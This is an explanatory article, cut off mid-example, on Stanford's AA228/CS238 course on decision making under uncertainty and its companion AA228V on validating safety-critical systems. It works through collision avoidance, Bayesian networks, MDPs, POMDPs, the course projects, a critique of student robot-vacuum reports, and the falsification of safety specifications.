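# Stanford's courses on decision making under uncertainty (AA228/CS238) and on validating safety-critical systems (AA228V/CS238V)

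## What AA228 teaches and how the course is built

AA228/CS238, Decision Making under Uncertainty, is a Stanford University course on how to compute good decisions when the outcomes of actions or the state of the world are uncertain. It is cross-listed in aeronautics and astronautics and in computer science. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, created the course. He also directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which researches automated decision systems for aircraft, cars and robots. A companion course, AA228V/CS238V, covers how to check before deployment that such systems will behave as intended.

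Students need only basic probability and fluency in a high-level programming language, according to Stanford University's autumn 2025 course page, *AA228/CS238 Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Attendance is optional, even for exams, and people outside the university can take the course through the Stanford Center for Professional Development. SISL's *aa228-notebook*, a page of course notebooks, lists Kochenderfer as the teacher.

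Before he came to Stanford, Kochenderfer taught a course on the subject at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre where he was on the staff. Guest lecturers in the later weeks showed how the methods were applied. Much of his textbook, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, came from that course (Kochenderfer, 2015).

It is less clear when the Stanford version began, but it was running by about 2016. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Algorithms for Decision Making*, thank the students who shaped the Stanford course "over the past six years". Kochenderfer joined the faculty in 2013, according to *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile page from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Kochenderfer (2014), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a slide deck dated 27 January, cites the unpublished textbook section by section. But the deck has no course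 number and covers about half of today's syllabus, so it looks more like a guest lecture than a week of a regular course.

### Collision avoidance: from fixed rules to a model

The problem behind much of this teaching is how to keep aircraft from colliding. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which queries nearby aircraft by radio. It infers their distance from the delay in the reply and their bearing from small differences in the signal received at its antennas. The reply also contains their altitude. If a collision looks possible, TCAS issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend at a given rate.

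Almost every step is uncertain. The measurements contain errors, the other aircraft may turn, and pilots respond to the advisories in very different ways, according to radar data. The system has to alert early enough to prevent a collision that could kill hundreds of people, but not so early that it frequently causes unnecessary manoeuvres.

An engineer can try to foresee every situation and write a rule for each. Kochenderfer calls this explicit programming and thinks it may work well for simple problems, but the designer must supply a complete strategy, and TCAS took decades of careful design. The alternative is to write down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, assign a numerical penalty to each bad outcome, and have a computer search for the rule with the best expected score. This approach still depends heavily on human judgement, which goes into the model and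 the penalties, where other engineers can inspect it.

*Problems*, an appendix to the 2022 textbook, contains a version of the aircraft collision avoidance problem small enough for students to solve. An intruder approaches head on. Each second, the system can issue no advisory or command a climb or descent at 5 m/s. The state consists of the relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical rate, the previous advisory and the seconds left until a potential collision. An advisory can change the vertical rate by at most 1 m/s per second, while random disturbances add −2, 0 or +2 m/s with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The penalty is 1 for coming within 50 metres when the aircraft pass and 0.01 for each change of advisory.

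With those two penalties, an extra change of advisory is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a near miss by more than one percentage point. Since the time to collision falls by exactly one second per step, a computer can work backwards from the end to find the best action for every state. Under the resulting policy (a rule that gives the action to take in each state), the system stays silent until the intruder is close, and nobody had to choose the alerting distance by hand.

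Kochenderfer's work at Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, applied this approach at full scale. According to his Stanford faculty profile, the work led to the establishment of the ACAS X program (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which Stanford HAI describes as an international standard for manned and unmanned aircraft. A University of Oxford speaker's note credits his research with having "contributed to" the standard. All three sources are short biographies, and Oxford's more cautious wording is probably better for an international standard. Still, the course's core method has gone into real aviation equipment.

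### Probabilities and preferences

The syllabus starts with how to represent uncertainty at all. Kochenderfer begins from comparisons. Suppose that for any two statements a person can judge one more plausible than the other, or both equally plausible, and that these judgements are transitive. Then a real number can represent each degree of belief, and some further assumptions force the numbers to obey the axioms of probability. Bayes' rule tells the person how to revise them when evidence arrives:

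$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

His example is a satellite that suddenly stops transmitting. The cause might be the power system, the radio on board or a fault on the ground, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which. A table listing the probability of every combination becomes unmanageable with many such variables, since even ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles that shows the direct dependencies between variables, with a probability table for each variable. If no variable has more than two direct causes, the ten tables together need at most 40 numbers. Students learn to compute probabilities from a given network, exactly or by sampling, and to estimate both the numbers and the graph from data.

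Next come preferences. If a person's choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome $s'$ a utility $U(s')$ such that the person always prefers the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,U(s')$$

This also determines the value of an observation, which is the expected gain in utility from seeing it before acting. The value is zero if no possible result would change the choice. The textbooks include a section on irrationality because people regularly violate the conditions.

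### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this to repeated decisions. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the decision maker always knows the current state.

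A policy can do better than a fixed plan because it lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Kochenderfer's 2014 slides illustrate this with a choice between two first moves. One leads to a certain 20 points. The other leads, with equal probability, to one of two junctions where 30 points lie behind one door and nothing behind the other, and the good door differs between the junctions. If the player must fix both moves in advance, the risky route averages 15 points, so the certain 20 is better. With a policy, the player can choose the door after seeing which junction they have reached, and gets 30 every time.

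The best achievable value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$U^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,U^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to. The unknown $U^*$ appears on both sides, so one solves the equation by repetition. Value iteration starts with all values at zero, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values settle.

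The slides show this on a 10-by-10 grid where a robot moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and one cell gives a reward of 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cells next to the reward are worth nothing after the first sweep and about 6.3 (0.9 × 0.7 × 10) after the second. The value then spreads outward one cell per sweep, and the neighbouring cells end up at about 8.15. With a discount factor of 0.5, they end up at about 3.7, and the reward adds little to the value of cells on the far side of the grid.

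Value iteration requires a known model. Reinforcement learning drops that requirement: the program must learn from the rewards it receives while acting. Each action then affects what the program earns now and also what it finds out, so it has to balance trying new actions against repeating those that have worked. Model-based methods estimate $T$ and $R$ from experience and then plan with the estimates. Model-free methods skip the model. The best known, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state and nudges it after every step:

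$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the program's previous estimate and the one based on the latest step.

### When the state is hidden

TCAS never knows exactly where the other aircraft is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision maker sees only imperfect observations of the state. It adds a set of possible observations and a sensor model $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The decision maker keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and revises it after each action and observation:

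$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, and the factor in front weights it by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the total makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a baby that is either sated or hungry. A caregiver can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. A hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%. Feeding always sates the baby. Without food, a sated baby has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry. The caregiver loses 10 points for each step the baby is hungry, 5 for each feeding and 0.5 for each time they sing. The discount factor is 0.9.

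Say the caregiver starts at 50/50, ignores the baby, and it cries. The two unnormalised beliefs are:

- sated: 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 0.045
- hungry: 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.440

Dividing each by their sum, 0.485, gives 9.3% for sated and 90.7% for hungry.

What to do with that number depends on the long-run values of the actions. In the 2014 slides Kochenderfer solves a version without singing but with the same probabilities, costs and discount factor, and gets these values, assuming good decisions afterwards:

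| Action now | Value if sated | Value if hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Do not feed | −16.31 | −38.25 |
| Feed | −19.67 | −29.67 |

An action's value under a belief is the weighted average of its row. When the probability of hunger is 90.7%, feeding is worth about −28.7 and not feeding about −36.2, so the caregiver should feed. The two averages are equal when the probability of hunger is about 28%. This threshold is well below one half because feeding subtracts 5 points once, while leaving a hungry baby unfed subtracts 10 points at every step.

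The same observation can therefore require opposite actions. If the caregiver starts with a 50% probability that the baby is hungry, ignores it, and it stays quiet, the probability falls to 21% and the caregiver should leave it alone. But if the baby cried first, the caregiver did nothing, and it then went quiet, the same formula starts from 90.7% and gives 71%. The caregiver should then feed the baby even though it is quiet. A rule such as "feed when it cries" gets this case wrong because it uses only the latest observation.

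Singing is included as a way to learn whether the baby is hungry. A hungry baby cries through a song 90% of the time and a sated one never does, so the caregiver learns more by singing than by just waiting. Yet the best policy over an unlimited horizon, plotted in *Problems*, doesn't include singing at any belief, because the extra information isn't worth the half-point penalty. It is worth it in some versions with a limited number of steps.

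Real problems have far more states than the baby problem's two, and exact solutions quickly become infeasible. Even in the two-action version of the baby problem, an eight-step plan must specify an action for each of 255 possible situations, so there are $2^{255}$ different plans. Much of the course is therefore about approximation. One approximation, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after the next step. It tends to fail where gathering information matters, as when a driver has to look over a shoulder before changing lanes, but Kochenderfer reports that it performs extremely well in airborne collision avoidance.

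No approximation can correct a wrong model. Kochenderfer and colleagues advise using simpler, more spread-out distributions when unsure of the model, because overconfident beliefs are brittle.

### From one textbook to the next

The 2015 book has six chapters of theory, all written by Kochenderfer except the one on cooperating agents, which Christopher Amato contributed. Five chapters on applications follow, some of which grew out of the guest lectures. They cover searching surveillance video for a person, speech recognition, collision avoidance, teams of unmanned aircraft, and the design of automation for human operators. The book is a little over 300 pages long and gives the algorithms in outline, without proofs.

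The 2022 book, which Kochenderfer wrote with Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, grew out of the Stanford course and is about twice as long as the earlier book. The authors arrange it by what the decision maker is uncertain about: the outcomes of actions, the model, the state, or the behaviour of other agents. They replace the application chapters with small practice problems, such as the crying baby, and add exercises. They also include working code for every algorithm in the programming language Julia, prioritizing readability over speed. New chapters cover policy gradients and actor-critic methods (ways to improve a policy by adjusting its parameters step by step), imitation learning, games among several agents, and policy validation. The validation chapter includes rare failures and adversarial testing, which AA228V also covers.

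Students lose the extended study of one real system. The 2015 chapter on collision avoidance followed a single design through sensor error, pilot response, safety analysis and flight test, and the newer book's table of contents lists nothing comparable.

### Grading and neighbouring courses

In autumn 2025 the 2022 book served as the official lecture notes. Stanford University divided the grade as follows:

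| Component | Share | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Programming projects | 20% | two at 10% each |
| Quizzes | 45% | three at 15% each |
| Final project | 35% | proposal 5%, status update 5%, paper or video 20%, peer review 5% |

The first project and the first quiz were ungraded. Students who scored below 70% on a quiz could earn back up to half the missing points by writing an analysis of their mistakes, up to a maximum score of 70%. Students could take the course for three or four units. The fourth unit required at least 30 more hours of work on the final project and a paper suitable for submission to a conference.

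Stanford offers two courses related to AA228. AA222/CS361, Engineering Design Optimization, runs in spring and teaches students to find the best design by systematic search. Stanford University's *Final Project* instructions for 2026 require students to describe an optimization method, apply it to a problem of their choice and measure how well it did. AA229/CS239 goes further into the research literature. Stanford University's *Advanced Topics in Sequential Decision Making* page for winter 2027 lists AA228 or CS221, an introductory AI course, as the prerequisite. Students teach a research paper to the class, implement its method in code and write an original paper.

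## Two competitions and a student project worked through

Both programming projects in AA228 are competitions. Students submit a solution file for each of three problems, a program scores the files, and the staff post the results on a leaderboard. For the final project, which has no leaderboard, students choose a decision problem, apply a method to it and report how well it worked.

### Project 1: which network fits the data?

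Students receive three tables of data and look for the Bayesian network that best fits each one. In autumn 2025 the tables had 8, 13 and 50 variables, according to Stanford University's *Project 1*. The first comes from records of Titanic passengers and the second from data on wine. The staff keep the source of the third secret.

A network fits well if it would have made the observed data likely. The complication is that nobody knows the numbers in the network's probability tables. The Bayesian score deals with this by averaging over all the values they could have. Suppose variable $i$ can take $r_i$ values. Let $m_{ijk}$ be the number of rows in which its parents (the variables with arrows into it) have their $j$-th combination of values and the variable itself has its $k$-th value. Let $m_{ij0}$ be the total over $k$. The project sets every pseudo-count to 1, which means that each count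 starts as if the program had already seen every value once. With every graph equally likely beforehand, the score of a graph $G$ on data $D$ is then

$$\ln P(D \mid G) = \sum_i \sum_j \left[ \ln \frac{(r_i-1)!}{(r_i-1+m_{ij0})!} + \sum_k \ln m_{ijk}! \right]$$

Suppose two variables, A and B, can each be 1 or 2, and the data has four rows: (1,1), (1,1), (2,2), (2,2). One can compute the score by predicting the rows one at a time. The probability of the next value is its count so far plus 1, divided by the number of rows so far plus 2.

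- **No edge.** A takes the values 1, 1, 2, 2, which have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30. B takes the same values, so it also gets 1/30. The data have probability 1/900, and the score is ln(1/900) ≈ −6.80.
- **An edge from A to B.** A still gets 1/30, but the program now predicts B separately for each value of A. In the two rows where A is 1, B is 1 both times, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The rows where A is 2 also give 1/3. The data have probability 1/30 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/270, and the score is about −5.60.

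The graph with the edge scores 3.3 times as high here, but adding an edge doesn't always raise the score. If the rows are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), knowing A doesn't help predict B. The graph without an edge still scores 1/900, but the graph with one scores 1/1080, because it needs two separate tables for B, each estimated from two rows. The score therefore penalizes needless edges without a separate term for complexity.

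A high score doesn't prove that the graph is right, though. In the first data set, an edge from B to A also gives 1/270, so the direction can't be determined from the data. When data are scarce, a graph that is too simple can score higher than the true one. *Structure Learning*, a chapter of the course textbook, gives an example with three variables, one of which weakly influences another, where a graph with no edges outscores the true one until there are about 5,000 samples.

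### Searching without trying every graph

With three variables there are 25 possible networks, so a program can score them all. With ten there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. With 50, even if edges can only run from earlier variables to later ones in a fixed order, there are 1,225 possible edges, each present or absent. That gives 2¹²²⁵ networks, or more than 10³⁶⁸, which is too many for any computer to go through.

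The textbook's first alternative is an algorithm called K2. The user supplies an order of the variables, and K2 starts with no edges. It takes the variables in turn and, for each, tries every earlier variable as a parent. It adds whichever parent raises the score most and repeats this until no further parent helps. Every edge runs from an earlier variable to a later one, so the graph can't contain a cycle. K2 is fast, but it can't correct a bad order.

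Local search doesn't need an ordering of the variables. It starts from a graph and scores every graph that differs by one added, removed or reversed edge. It moves to the best one and stops when none improves the score. An empty graph on 50 variables has 2,450 neighbours. Scoring them all is manageable because the score is a sum of one term per variable, so adding an edge changes only the term for the variable it points to.

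Both methods can get stuck. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and C records whether they match. A and B together determine C, but neither alone helps predict it. Adding a first edge to an empty graph therefore usually won't raise the score, so a search that adds one edge at a time will stop there. Common remedies are to restart from random graphs or to accept some moves that lower the score. *Structure Learning* also describes tabu search, which keeps a list of recently visited graphs and avoids returning to them.

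Students may not use any software package for structure learning, so they have to write the score function themselves. Running time and computing power are unlimited, which gives people with patience or a good machine an advantage on the leaderboard, but this matters much less for the grade. The three graphs count for 60% of the project, and Stanford University promises full credit to anyone who implements a reasonable algorithm, beats a baseline score and completes the write-up. The write-up makes up the other 40%, split evenly between a description of the algorithm, the running times, pictures of the graphs and the code.

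Students may consult AI tools such as ChatGPT "for guidance and advice only". They must write all code themselves and may not paste it from elsewhere. An older, undated edition of Stanford University's *Project 1*, which has 12 variables in the wine data instead of 13, has no rule on AI tools. The newer rule probably relies mostly on students' honesty, since the staff don't promise to run the code that students submit.

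### Project 2: learning from someone else's moves

In Project 2 students get neither a model nor a simulator to practise on. They get a file of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and have to produce a policy. An earlier, undated handout, Stanford University's *Project 2*, describes these problems:

| Data set | Problem | States | Actions | Discount factor |
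|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10-by-10 grid | 100 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Medium | Mountain car | 50,000 | 7 | none |
| Large | Secret | 10,101,010 | 125 | 0.95 |

In the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can reach a flag on the hill. The autumn 2025 README of *AA228-CS238-Student*, Stanford University's repository with the course's data files, still lists a 10-by-10 grid, the mountain car and a secret problem. It doesn't say how many states the last two have, so those figures may have changed.

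Q-learning works on such a file because it needs only one transition at a time. Suppose a row from the grid records a move to the right from state 12 to state 13 with a reward of 0. The current estimate for moving right in state 12 is 2, the best action in state 13 has an estimate of 6, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is

$$Q(12, \text{right}) \leftarrow 2 + 0.1\,(0 + 0.95 \times 6 - 2) = 2.37$$

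The program goes through the file many times because each update carries value back by only one move. If the only reward is at the goal, the first pass may change little beyond the estimates for the move that reaches the goal. Going through recorded runs backwards speeds this up.

With a fixed file, the program doesn't have to choose between exploring and exploiting, but it also can't try an action that nobody recorded. If all estimates start at zero and the recorded actions lead to negative rewards, an action with no data keeps its estimate of zero and looks like the best choice. The error then spreads to other states, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. A student can avoid this by considering only recorded actions or by giving the others a low starting value.

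Some states may not appear in the file at all, yet the solution must name an action for every one. Stanford University leaves this to the students' judgement and suggests looking for structure in the data. A simple fix for the mountain car is to copy the action from the nearest recorded position and speed. *Model-Free Methods*, the textbook chapter on Q-learning, offers a more general answer, which is to replace the table of estimates with a function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ that has far fewer parameters $\theta$. Each transition then adjusts the parameters:

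$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \big) \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

An update for one state now also changes the estimates for similar states, including those without data. Sharing estimates this way is almost unavoidable for the large problem in the older handout, where a full table would have about 1.26 billion entries. The accuracy of the estimates for states without data depends on whether states the function represents as similar actually behave alike.

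To score a policy, the staff simulate it from starting states drawn from a fixed distribution and average the total reward. In the older handout, the leaderboard shows this average minus the score of a policy that acts at random, so a policy with a score of zero does no better than chance. A wrong action in a state that the policy never reaches does not lower the score. Students can compute their exact Project 1 score on their own computers, but here they cannot compute the true score from the file.

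### The final project

For the final project, students pick almost any decision problem with uncertainty in it. Stanford encourages groups of two or three but grades everyone by the same standard. Students may use existing software, unlike in the first two projects.

The proposal can be as short as a paragraph. It describes the problem, why it is a decision problem and where the uncertainty comes from. It doesn't have to name a method. A one-page status update follows. The final report is either a paper of four to six pages or a video of two to three minutes for one person and three to five for a group. Each student then writes one-page anonymous reviews of two other projects.

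The report is marked out of 120 points. Handing it in earns 20, and each of these ten criteria earns up to 10:

- clear statement of the problem
- clear statement of the approach
- reasons for choosing the approach
- quantitative analysis and results
- drawings, graphs and tables
- discussion and conclusion, including limitations
- references and prior work
- structure
- quality of writing or presentation
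- abstract or overview

Students get no points for a method that performs well, so a careful report of a failure can get full marks. An older version of the instructions, which had no video option or status update, listed "significance of contribution" among the criteria, but the current version does not.

### A robot vacuum looks for the door

In one recurring project, a robot vacuum cleaner has a map of the room but no information about its position. It has to leave through a door without falling down a staircase. It can carry either a laser sensor that measures distance to obstacles or just a bumper that registers contact. With the bumper, it has to hit walls to locate itself. SISL's *RoombaPOMDPs* (2018) provides the simulator.

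*Offline and Online POMDP Solution Approaches for Roomba Navigation* (Cash and Persson, 2018) compares three methods on the bumper version, using three rooms that differ only in where the door and stairs are. A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the door, −1 if it falls and 0 if it is still in the room after 100 steps.

**QMDP** first solves the problem as if the robot could always see its position. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then picks the action with the highest average value under the current belief:

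$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

*Offline Belief State Planning*, the textbook chapter on QMDP, identifies a flaw in these values, which is that they assume perfect knowledge from the next step on. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two places. In one, the door is to the left and the stairs are to the right, and in the other they are reversed. The door gives a reward of 10, the stairs a penalty of 10, touching a wall a penalty of 1, and each step a penalty of 0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. Driving left or right is then worth −0.1 on average. Touching a wall has a QMDP value of about 8.3, because QMDP assumes the robot will know the way afterwards. It makes the same assumption about turning on the spot, which has a higher value of about 9.3 because there is no penalty for contact. The robot therefore turns, but because it learns nothing by turning, it faces the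 same choice again.

**POMCP** (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) plans afresh before each move, using a simulator. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. To plan, it repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw one particle and treat it as the true state.
2. Simulate a sequence of actions and observations, and store each sequence as a path in a tree. At each point $h$ in the tree, choose the action that maximizes $Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$. Here $N$ counts earlier visits, so the second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.
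3. On reaching a new part of the tree, estimate the remaining reward by following a simple rule to the end. This is called a rollout.
4. Use the total to update the average value of every action along the path.

The robot takes the action with the best average, observes the result and updates its particles. Because the tree branches on observations, the plan can have the robot turn left after a bump and drive on otherwise. The planner can therefore account for the value of the information a bump provides, which QMDP can't do.

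**POMCPOW** adapts POMCP to continuous observations, such as laser distances. In ordinary POMCP, nearly every simulated distance would be new and start its own branch with a single particle, so the planner would treat the state there as certain. POMCPOW limits the number of branches and keeps several particles in each, weighted by how likely the observation is given each particle.

Cash and Persson ran each method ten times per room, with the same ten random seeds. The average scores were:

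| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| POMCP | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| POMCPOW | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

### Do the conclusions hold?

Cash and Persson conclude that POMCP and POMCPOW outperform QMDP, and that POMCPOW is slightly better than POMCP. Their explanation for QMDP's zeros is convincing, because they observed that the robot took no actions to reduce its uncertainty and that it quickly found the door when they gave it full knowledge of its position.

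The comparison with POMCP is weaker. POMCP is ahead on average over the three rooms, at 0.23, but only because of room 1. In rooms 2 and 3 its robot fell down the stairs more often than it reached the door, so a robot that never left the room would have scored higher by their measure. One possible cause is the rollout rule, which they designed to be nearly optimal for a robot that knows its position. The rule raised POMCP's success rate from 70% to 100% in one set of ten runs, but it also makes POMCP underestimate the danger when the robot may be wrong about where the stairs are.

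The evidence that POMCPOW beats POMCP comes almost entirely from room 3. The methods tie in room 1, and the gap in room 2 is equivalent to one run in ten ending at the door instead of on the stairs. The gap of 0.7 in room 3 is larger, but it could still be partly luck. Judging how likely that is would require knowing how many runs ended in falls and how many in timeouts, which Cash and Persson don't report. There is also little reason to expect a large gap, because the bumper version has only four possible observations (contact, no contact, door and stairs), so the problem POMCPOW was built to solve hardly arises.

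They had also tuned the settings on the same ten seeds they used for the table. To their credit, they say so, and they tested POMCPOW in room 1 on ten new seeds, where its average score fell from 1.0 to 0.5. Yet they report a success rate of 100% and a failure rate of 0% for this test. That can't be right under their scoring, because the average would be 1.0 if every run had reached the door. With no falls, a score of 0.5 means that five runs reached the door and five ran out of time. Perhaps they calculated the rates using only the runs that ended at the door or the stairs.

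On that reading, the robot succeeded in ten out of ten runs on the old seeds and five out of ten on the new ones. If both sets were equally hard for the tuned planner, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so over-tuning is a more likely explanation than luck. They didn't repeat the test for POMCP or for the other rooms, so their report doesn't show which planner is better on fresh seeds. The results are also in doubt because of a bug that sometimes left the simulated robot stuck at a corner while its belief moved on through the room.

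### Other attempts at the same problem

Seritan, in *Tuning online algorithms for autonomous agents*, tested POMCPOW much more thoroughly on the bumper version, with runs from a whole grid of starting positions. Each row of the results took a couple of days to compute:

| Reward for exit | Search depth | Step limit | Mean reward | Reached door | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 400 | −2.56 | 46.1% | 33.6% |
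| 100 | 20 | 400 | 0.71 | 44.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 200 | 400 | −2.54 | 39.4% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 200 | 4,000 | −2.58 | 61.9% | 38.1% |

The robot fell in about a third of the runs under every setting, which makes Cash and Persson's perfect score in room 1 look even less typical. The last two rows differ only in the step limit. With more steps, every run finished, and about three quarters of the runs that had been unfinished ended at the door.

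The mean reward is almost the same in both rows, although the share of robots reaching the door rose by more than 20 percentage points. Seritan also shows two runs from the same spot with different headings. The run that reached the door earned −2.94 and the one that fell down the stairs earned −2.52, so the planner's own measure ranked the fall higher. Discounting probably explains this. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a penalty of 10 after 88 steps counts for only 0.11. Seritan advises checking the reward function against real outcomes, which is probably the most useful lesson in any of the vacuum reports.

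Chen's *Solving Escape Roomba* compares POMCP with a hand-written rule that has the robot bump along the wall three times to find its position and then head for the door. The rule averaged −4.0 and POMCP −6.7 over 15 runs each, but the standard errors were about 5, so the difference means little. Each method's average is also exactly the same in room 1 as in room 3, so Chen may have run one room twice by mistake. Chen also found a fault in the belief update, which sometimes ruled out the robot's true position. The robot then drove in circles, as if it had already reached the door.

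Other students chose problems further from the standard one. In *POMDP-Robot-Cave-Simulation*, the GitHub user ardenschager simulated a robot with faulty sensors that crosses a cave while parts of it collapse. In *Using POMDPs to Learn Language in a Spatial Reference Game*, Mirchandani, Lian and Newman studied whether a program can learn what words mean while doing another task. In their game, a listener has to find a goal in a room without knowing its own position. A speaker who can see the goal gives one of four commands, meaning up, down, left or right.

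They ran 100 simulations per condition with POMCPOW, after POMCP kept getting stuck between two states. When the listener only had to reach the goal, it took 11.3 steps on average if it knew what the commands meant and 12.1 if it didn't, a difference well within chance. The commands helped even a listener that didn't know their meanings, because each one is given only in a certain part of the room and so reveals roughly where the listener is. Mirchandani and colleagues then changed the task so that a run ended only once the listener had also learned all four meanings. A listener that didn't know the meanings at the start took 98 steps on average, compared with 11 for one that did. The real gap is probably larger, because these averages leave out runs that took more than 200 steps.

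## The course on validating safety-critical systems

The robot vacuum fell down the stairs often enough that a few simulated runs revealed the problem. AA228V/CS238V, Validation of Safety Critical Systems, also teaches students to find failures so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never produce one, and to estimate their probability.

Stanford probably first offered the course in winter 2025, since Stanford University's *Stanford AA228V/CS238V Programming Projects* lists a teaching team for that term. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, an interview published in May 2025, Kochenderfer called it the first course of its kind at Stanford and said his group had offered it "last year", which would mean 2024 unless he was speaking loosely. Sydney Katz, a co-author of the course textbook, taught it in winter 2026, according to Stanford University.

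Much of the material is older than the course. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out three tasks: find any failure, find the most likely failure, and estimate the probability of failure. In 2023, Anthony Corso taught *Robust and Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a one-week Stanford Center for Professional Development course with a two-hour lecture each day. The fourth day covered finding failures and estimating their probability. The other days covered broader topics, from machine learning on data that differ from the training data to AI governance.

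The first three programming projects in AA228V match the survey's three tasks. The fourth is on reachability analysis, a kind of formal verification, which the survey leaves out.

| Project | What students compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any run that violates the specification (a light introduction) |
| 1 | The most likely run that does so |
| 2 | The probability of a violation |
| 3 | The volume of a reachable set |

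### From a sentence to a number

Every validation problem in the course consists of a system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For collision avoidance, the system is the policy that issues advisories. The environment includes the other aircraft, the pilots and the sensors.

Corso and colleagues put everything random in a run, such as sensor errors, gusts and the other aircraft's turns, into a list of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$. Once the system and environment are fixed, the disturbances determine the run, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. A probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$ describes how likely each list of disturbances is in normal operation.

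Suppose the specification is "always stay more than 50 metres apart". A computer could simply report whether a run satisfies it, but a number is more useful. If $d_t$ is the separation at time $t$, the robustness of the run is

$$\rho = \min_t d_t - 50$$

A run with separations of 400, 180, 90 and 240 metres has a robustness of 40. If the third separation is 35 metres instead, the robustness is −15. A positive value means the aircraft met the specification, and its size is the margin.

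The same idea works for more complicated specifications written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. One of the survey's examples requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. With horizontal and vertical separations $h_t$ and $v_t$, the robustness is

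$$\rho = \min_t \max(h_t - 500,\; v_t - 100)$$

The formula takes the maximum because the aircraft only need to be far enough apart in one direction. The drawback is that the value depends only on the larger of the two quantities. When the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 20 feet apart vertically, the value is 1,500, and a small change in altitude does not affect it. A search therefore cannot tell from the value that the aircraft are already at nearly the same altitude. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the variables as a remedy, but this requires their ranges, which an engineer may not know in advance.

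A specification can also leave out something important. A system that sent every aircraft into a steep dive might keep them 50 metres apart.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for a simulated run that violates the specification. With robustness as the score, it becomes the problem of finding disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ that minimize $\rho(f(\mathbf{x}))$, and the search stops once this value falls to zero or below. Unlike random search, an optimizer can use runs that don't fail to guide the search. For example, it can try variations of a run that had 5 metres to spare, since that run came closer to failure than one that had 300.

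None of this requires knowing how the system works inside. The program only has to run the simulation, so it can test a neural network or a supplier's closed-source software. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state. They controlled the disturbances only through the seed of its random number generator. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of planning methods that includes POMCP. The disturbances are the planner's actions, and it receives a reward for causing a failure.

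A failure found this way may be absurdly unlikely. Suppose two aircraft would pass 100 metres apart in still air, and ten independent gusts each change that distance by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 metres. Gusts that add up to −50 metres cause a violation. Here are two ways to get there:

- One gust of −50 metres and nine of zero. The single gust is ten standard deviations from the mean.
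- Ten gusts of −5 metres. Each is one standard deviation from the mean, which is quite ordinary.

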